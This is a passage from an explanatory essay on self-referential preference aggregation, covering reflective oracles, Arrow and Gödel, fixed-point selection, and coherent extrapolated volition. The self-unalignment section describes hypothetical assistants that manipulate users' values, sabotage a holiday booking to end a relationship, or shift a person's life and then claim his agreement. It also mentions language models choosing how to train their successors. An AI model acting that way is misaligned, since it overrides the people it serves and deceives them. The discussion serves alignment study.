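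Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a list of strategies that avoids this problem. The list contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about which strategies on the list the other players are using. If players know which repeated game they are in and have suitable beliefs, they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also find limit-computable strategies that do this when the players don't know the game.

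Earlier impossibility theorems don't apply because they assume that each random strategy has a similar deterministic one on the list. Here the list includes a strategy that asks the oracle about a different program at each step and then does the opposite, and no deterministic strategy on the list can match it at every step.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that predict a universe containing themselves. Its oracle has to answer questions about a system that includes the oracle, and at least one such oracle exists.

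Kusum studies a predictor that comes even closer to an aggregator counting its own preferences. The predictor combines the forecasts of every program in a large class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Such a predictor usually falls outside the class it combines, but a reflective oracle makes it a member. Its cumulative performance is then never worse than any other member's by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that member's description.

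Other members of the class can use the combined predictor's forecasts, revise some of them and still belong to the class. Suppose every second digit in a sequence repeats the digit before it, and the rest follow no computable pattern. One member can predict the repeated digits and copy the combined predictor's forecasts for the others. The combined predictor can't do much worse than this member, so it eventually learns to predict the repeated digits too.

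An aggregator of preferences could be one of its own inputs in the same way, but it would need different weights. Favouring short descriptions is reasonable when predicting a sequence, but having simple tastes isn't a reason to give someone more influence over the vacant plot.

### Sentences about their own probability

Alfred Tarski, who also proved the fixed-point theorem, showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain the liar sentence. This result helped inspire reflective oracles.

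A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that it can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to its sentences. The reasoner can know these probabilities to any precision short of perfect. If a sentence has a probability strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

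Suppose a reasoner has to assign a probability to the sentence "This sentence has a probability below 30%." If the probability were 20%, the reasoner would be certain that it was between 10% and 30%, and so certain that the sentence was true. If it were 40%, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false. So the probability must be exactly 30%. But the reasoner can't be certain of this, because it would then be certain that the sentence was false. It is certain only that the probability is extremely close to 30%, and it assigns a 30% chance to the probability being slightly lower.

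The program that queried the oracle about itself with p = 0.3 and returned the opposite answer had the same probability. The oracle avoided the contradiction by answering at random, while the reasoner here avoids it by being slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Both results rely on Kakutani's theorem. The 2013 proof doesn't show how to compute the probabilities.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a little exact self-knowledge is enough to bring the contradiction back. It adds to a minimal theory of probability the principle that anyone who is certain of something is certain that they are certain of it. The contradiction comes from a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner isn't certain of it. If the reasoner were certain of this sentence, they would be certain that they were certain of it, and so certain that it was false. They therefore can't be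 certain of it. But this proves the sentence, and the theory requires the reasoner to be certain of everything it proves, including this sentence.

Dana could use such probabilities to hold consistent beliefs about her own recommendation, but she would still need a rule for turning people's preferences into that recommendation.

### Arrow and Gödel in one framework

Kurt Gödel used self-reference to prove that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) describes his theorem and Arrow's with the same mathematical object, called a Self-Reference System. It has expressions, simpler objects called constants, a way to encode each expression as a constant, and a way to apply an expression to a constant.

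| | Arithmetic | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Formulas | Complete sets of ballots |
| Constants | Numbers | Single rankings |
| Encoding | Give a formula its code number | Combine the ballots into a group ranking |
| Application | Put a number into a formula | Merge a ranking into one voter's ballot |

Self-reference occurs when we apply an expression to its own encoding. In arithmetic, this means putting a formula's code number into the formula to produce a statement about itself. Gödel's proof uses a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable in the theory. In voting, self-reference means merging the group's ranking back into one of the ballots that helped produce it, although the ballot itself doesn't mention that ranking.

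The merged ballot is as strict as possible using only strict preferences that both rankings share. If Dana ranks the garden first, the playground second and the car park third, and the group reverses the first two, the merged ballot has the garden and the playground tied above the car park. Merging leaves her ballot unchanged exactly when the group shares all her strict preferences. If this happens for every possible set of ballots, she is a dictator, so Livson and Prokopenko can define dictatorship in terms of fixed points.

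Livson and Prokopenko connect the theorems by asking whether contradictions between expressions remain visible after encoding. Under a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions but has no dictator, some pair of completely opposed sets of ballots produces the same contradictory cycle, so nobody can tell them apart from the outcome alone. In arithmetic, a suitably consistent theory's own formula for provability does preserve contradictions, and they show that such a theory must be incomplete.

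They acknowledge that fixed points have opposite effects in the two cases. In arithmetic, a fixed point produces Gödel's unprovable sentence. In voting, a fixed point for every set of ballots means there is a dictator, which prevents the contradictory cycles. They also use "incomputable" broadly, for properties that we can't establish without contradiction, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Dana can still calculate the result of any particular vote on her street.

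Livson and Prokopenko's framework only partly covers a voter who wants whatever the group recommends. Dana's ballot has to equal the group's ranking, but merging can leave her ballot unchanged even when the two differ. For example, if she is indifferent between all the options, merging never changes her ballot, even if the group prefers the playground. Livson and Prokopenko also define a second kind of merging, which combines the strict preferences of both rankings. It leaves her ballot unchanged exactly when the ballot already contains all the group's strict preferences.

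A ballot that passes both tests is identical to the group's ranking, so the framework can express Dana's equation. But Livson and Prokopenko study rules that pass these tests for every set of ballots. Dana's neighbours have particular preferences, and she can't work out how many ballots would be consistent with them just from knowing that a rule isn't a dictatorship.

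## If several answers are consistent, which one should the aggregator adopt?

Banach's theorem is the only one in the last section that guarantees a single answer. When there are several, Dana has to choose among them, and reasonable ways of choosing give different answers. We can test them on a system in which Ada's utility is the square root of Ben's and his is the square root of hers. It has exactly two solutions, one where both utilities are 0 and one where both are 1.

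### Testing the criteria on Ada and Ben

Dana could start from Ada's and Ben's present utilities and update them until they settle. If both start above 0, however slightly, they approach 1. If Ada's starts at 0 and Ben's at 0.5, the result depends on which is updated first. If Ada's is, both approach 1, and if Ben's is, both end at 0. If Dana updates both at once, they never settle, because one of them is always at 0 while the other approaches 1. So this method needs a starting point and sometimes an order of updating.

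Dana could instead pick the solution that is best for everyone, which here is 1 and 1. But such a solution doesn't always exist. Ray and Vohra mention that people who intensely dislike each other can have lopsided solutions. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1. Ada's utility is (1 − u)², where u is Ben's utility, and Ben's depends on Ada's in the same way. Then Ada can have 0 and Ben 1, or the reverse, or both can have about 0.38. Each lopsided solution is best for one of them and worst for the other.

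A coin toss makes sense for this hostile pair. If it decides who gets 1, each can expect 0.5, more than the 0.38 from the equal solution. For the original pair, a coin toss only adds a risk that both end up with 0. A coin toss also gives every solution the same chance, whatever people want. For example, when Dana's neighbours had cyclic preferences and she could break ties, all six strict rankings were consistent, so a fair lottery would put each option first a third of the time.

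The least solution, 0 and 0, might appeal to someone who thinks Ada and Ben shouldn't count as happy when each one's only reason to be happy is the other's happiness.

Dana could also apply a standard from outside the system. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a forum post about processes that help decide where they themselves stop, suggests staying close to the starting point, and also working out what a nasty result would look like and avoiding it. These two standards can conflict. If Ada and Ben both start at 0.1, then 0 is the closer solution, but it is also the miserable one.

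| Criterion | Result if both start at 0.1 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated updating | 1 and 1 | People's present utilities are the right place to start |
| Best for everyone | 1 and 1 | One solution suits everybody |
| Least solution | 0 and 0 | Utility needs a source outside the circle |
| Fair lottery | Either | Every solution deserves the same chance |
| Closest to the start | 0 and 0 | Large changes are bad in themselves |
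| Avoiding nasty results | 1 and 1 | We can recognise a bad result in advance |

### The least solution or the greatest?

Economists have debated a similar choice in models of planning over time, where a person's utility today depends on today's consumption and tomorrow's utility. *Thompson Aggregators, Scott Continuous Koopmans Operators, and Least Fixed Point Theory* (Becker and Rincón-Zapatero, 2020) gives an example in which utility today is half the square root of today's consumption plus half the square root of tomorrow's utility. If the person will never consume anything, constant utilities of 0 and 0.25 are both consistent, even though the 0.25 comes entirely from the utility of later days.

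Becker and Rincón-Zapatero recommend the least solution because we can calculate it in steps, each of which needs information about only finitely many days and adds to what we knew before. Suppose the person consumes 1 unit every day. We start by assuming a utility of 0. Counting one day's consumption gives 0.5, two days gives 0.85 and three days gives 0.96, and the results approach 1. Working down to the greatest solution needs information about the whole infinite future from the beginning.

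This argument gives only limited support to the answer of 0 and 0 for Ada and Ben. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero are not interested in solutions that are zero everywhere, and their assumptions rule these out because any consumption today is worth something even if tomorrow's utility is 0. Nothing in Ada and Ben's case corresponds to consumption.

Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, favour the greatest solution, though they admit that the least can seem more natural because it is the limit of plans with a finite horizon. Under their assumptions, a person can always achieve the greatest value by following one unchanging rule of behaviour, but this isn't true of the least value. In one of their examples, the least value is 0 and two actions look equally good. If we calculate utilities from the bottom up, repeating either action forever gives −1. The person can get close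 to 0 only by switching actions, for instance by repeating one of these two for a long time and then taking a third.

Another of their examples shows a drawback of the greatest solution. Suppose someone has a cake of size 1. The cake's value is 0.9 for each unit they eat today plus the value of what they leave for tomorrow, but it can't exceed the cake's current size. In the least solution, the cake is worth 0.9 no matter when they eat it. In the greatest solution, it is worth 1, but they can get this value only by never eating any, so each day all of the cake's value comes from having it tomorrow.

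Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest solution only when every solution is a legitimate aim for the planner, and a cake that nobody ever eats may not qualify. They also point out that if each plan has only one consistent utility, the best achievable value is unique too, so several values can arise only when the equations don't fully specify what the planner wants. Ada's and Ben's equations are incomplete in the same way. When Dana chooses 1 and 1, she adds information about their feelings that the equations left out.

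For votes, which answer is "least" or "greatest" depends on how we order the options. When Dana's neighbours split 5–5 over closing the street, both "no" and "yes" were consistent ballots for her, and "no" was the least and "yes" the greatest only because we had ranked "no" below "yes". If the proposal had been to keep the street open, the same criterion would have chosen the opposite policy.

### Samuelson's ladder

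One way to try to avoid the choice is to build up people's concern for one another in stages. Samuelson (1981), in *Bergsonian welfare economics*, defended Abram Bergson's approach, in which social welfare is a function of individual utilities. Ray and Vohra recount that Samuelson called private utilities first-order. Second-order utilities depend on everybody's first-order utilities, third-order utilities depend on one's own goods and other people's second-order utilities, and so on.

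Suppose Ada's first-order utility is 6 and Ben's is 2, and at every later stage each person adds half of the other's utility from the previous stage.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 6 | 2 |
| Second-order | 7 | 5 |
| Third-order | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Fourth-order | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| Limit | 9.33 | 6.67 |

At the limit, Ada's utility is 4/3 of her own first-order utility plus 2/3 of Ben's. This illustrates why Samuelson saw no need to continue through every stage to the limit. The limit is just another function of first-order utilities, so we could have given Ada those weights at the second stage and stopped there.

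This is a good reason not to worry about the limit when there is only one solution, but there can be two. Suppose Ada and Ben have some goods, and we add their first-order utilities to the square roots. If both first-order utilities are 0.01, the ladder goes through 0.11, 0.34 and 0.59 and approaches 1.02, which is the only solution. If both are 0, the ladder stays at 0, although final utilities of 1 and 1 are also consistent. The ladder therefore makes final utility a function of first-order utilities, but this function jumps from 0 to about 1 as soon as the first-order utilities rise above 0.

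So the ladder settles the choice only if we accept its starting point. When people wish one another well and nobody's utility is negative, climbing the ladder is the same calculation Becker and Rincón-Zapatero use, and it leads to the least solution. That solution suits an aggregator who thinks all utility should come originally from somebody's own goods. Someone who thinks two people can be happy simply because they love each other has no reason to start at the bottom. Samuelson's point doesn't refute their view, because it concerns where the ladder leads, not whether other solutions are legitimate.

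The ladder also doesn't always work. If Ada and Ben each have a small burden, with a first-order utility of −0.01, their equations have two solutions, one at about 0.98 each and the other at about 0.0001 each. The ladder reaches neither, because its next step requires the square root of a negative number.

### Choosing by expected utility

Another proposal is to adopt the consistent answer with the highest expected utility. This is most convincing for beliefs that make themselves true. Suppose a pill will cure Cleo if she believes it will, even though she knows it is a placebo. She will be right whether she expects a cure or expects none, so she may as well expect the cure, because she wants to get well.

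The same reasoning applies to ordinary decisions. If Cleo always does what she expects herself to do, every expectation about her actions is accurate, so choosing the expectation with the best consequences is the same as choosing the best action.

With two people, the answer depends on who chooses. If Ada can pick a consistent answer and Ben can only respond to it, she gets the one that is best for her, which in the hostile pair gives her 1 and him 0. If both try to pick, the criterion doesn't determine the outcome.

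Cleo can compare the two beliefs because her wish to get well is the same under both. Dana can't compare her options this way if she is choosing her own preference. In the example with rescaled utilities, Ada spoke for 70% of the street and wanted a garden, Ben spoke for 30% and wanted a car park, and Dana could consistently favour either. The table shows how each solution scores by different standards.

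| Standard | Dana favours the garden | Dana favours the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's utility in that solution | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of someone who favours the garden | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of someone who favours the car park | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbours' weighted total | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If Dana judges each solution by the preferences she would have in it, the solutions tie. To break the tie, she needs a utility function that she fixed beforehand, such as her neighbours' total utility. But if that total is a good enough standard for choosing her preferences, she could use it to choose between the garden and the car park directly, which would make the self-referring equation unnecessary.

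The criterion is more useful when Dana's earlier preference is too weak to outweigh anyone else's. If she slightly prefers a quiet street, she can vote on that basis when the others split 5–5, and still vote with the majority otherwise.

Sometimes there is no highest utility to choose. When the rule returned the highest utility that anyone has, Dana's entry for the playground could consistently be any number from 1 upwards. The playground is the same in all of these solutions, so looking for the highest number would be a mistake even if it existed.

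### The dispute over self-unalignment

The same problem can arise for a single person as for a street. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how to build AI systems that do what people want when people are in conflict with themselves. It describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into actions. "What the person wants" could mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

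Kulveit and Hadshar think each reading can go wrong. An assistant that follows the mechanism's output might respond to a request for help with productivity by making the person stop caring about friends, family and art. An assistant that looks at the parts behind the output might be asked for a holiday destination, conclude that the person secretly wants to leave their partner, and book somewhere horrible to cause the break-up.

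Kulveit and Hadshar argue that asking people which of their desires they want to have only moves the conflict up a level, because many combinations of preferences and preferences about preferences may be stable, possibly infinitely many.

Suppose Ben gives a share x of his attention to work and the rest to his family, and the share he gives to work affects how much he thinks he ought to give. If he thinks the right share is 3x² − 2x³, there are three shares he would be content with: none, half and all. Half is unstable, because if he starts at 45% and keeps following his own advice, his share falls to 43%, 39% and 34%, and approaches zero. It approaches 100% if he starts at 55%.

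Ben would approve of either life once he was living it, so his approval wouldn't show that he had ended up in the right one. An assistant that moved him from 45% to 55% could change his whole future and afterwards claim that he agreed with it.

The process can also favour some parts of a person for reasons unrelated to what those parts value. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, it tends over time to give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If the players are parts of a person, a part could lose influence because it was bad at forecasting, which Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel". They also worry that bargaining and markets between the parts may favour values that are easy to compute.

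In the comments, Charlie Steiner replied that it would be wild to expect only one fixed point, because there are many ways to describe a person as having preferences, and any process that claims a unique answer must build in a bias somewhere. Steiner thought that plenty of the fixed points are good, that none is the single right one, and that we only need a process of reasoning that is trustworthy by our own standards.

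This reply fits many of the cases on Dana's street. Her ballots became unique when we added a phantom voter, and the pure altruists' utilities became unique when we gave each of them a private share. Both devices add something the original preferences didn't contain. People also accept that someone could have lived several different good lives, so it isn't obvious that an aggregator must find a single right answer.

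Kulveit answered that the real concern was starting a process without understanding it and ending up somewhere bad, not having more than one fixed point. Kulveit would trust people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of increasingly powerful language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner accepted this answer.

So the two largely agree that the process matters more than finding a unique answer. It remains unclear what makes a process trustworthy by our own standards. At 45%, Ben approves of moving to 43%, and he approves of each later step when he gets to it, but he doesn't now approve of giving up work entirely. The process passes if he only has to approve each step at the time, but fails if he has to approve the end result in advance. In that case he should stop after one round, as the narrator who averaged with Alice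 should have done. Requiring approval in advance gives better protection against bad results, but it also prevents Ben from learning anything that would change his standards.

### Extrapolating views about extrapolation

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, takes learning into account, because the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought further. Yudkowsky's definition also requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish, so the AI has to extrapolate their views about extrapolation too.

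Suppose Ada thinks the right method is to give everyone more facts and time to think alone, and Ben thinks it is to have everyone talk with the neighbours for years. Each method might lead the whole street to prefer that same method. Both would then be consistent, as all four voting rules were for the nineteen voters. Each method might instead lead people to prefer the other, in which case neither would be consistent.

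A preference utilitarian can face this circle without any AI. Many people reject utilitarianism and have preferences about how others should reason morally. If utilitarians count these preferences and they outweigh the rest, then by their own method utilitarians should stop adding up preferences. Extrapolating people's preferences first might change the result, but utilitarians would still have to justify the method of extrapolation, and the only evidence they can use seems to be what people now think about such methods.

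The best defence of including these views is that leaving them out would be worse, because somebody would have to choose a method for everyone and the result would depend on that person's opinions. The circularity might also be harmless in practice. If most methods that people find reasonable lead them towards the same improved method, it hardly matters which one they start with, just as Dana's starting guess doesn't matter when her rule is a contraction.

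Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. An aggregator could likewise adopt only what all its fixed points have in common. When two people ranked the options C-A-B and B-C-A, Dana had three consistent rankings, and all three put C above A. She could recommend C over A and say nothing about B. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it may leave her with nothing to recommend. In the three-voter cycle, the six consistent rankings don't all agree on any pair of options. If she recommends nothing, the plot stays empty, so that isn't neutral either.

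The strongest objection is that the AI has to use some method before it can find out which method people would prefer. If different starting methods lead to different results, the designer still decides the outcome by choosing the starting method, even though the outcome appears to be the people's own choice. People can't check the result by asking whether they would endorse it after extrapolation, because every self-endorsing method passes that test. A skilled philosopher can also sometimes lead people to a conclusion they would have been right to refuse, through steps that each seem plausible.

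Kulveit and Hadshar think coherent extrapolated volition at least aims at the right problem, but they regard it as a list of desirable properties that nobody has yet turned into training objectives or code. They would also like people to deliberate about their values for thousands of years, but note that an AI would already need to be well aligned before anyone could trust it to oversee this.
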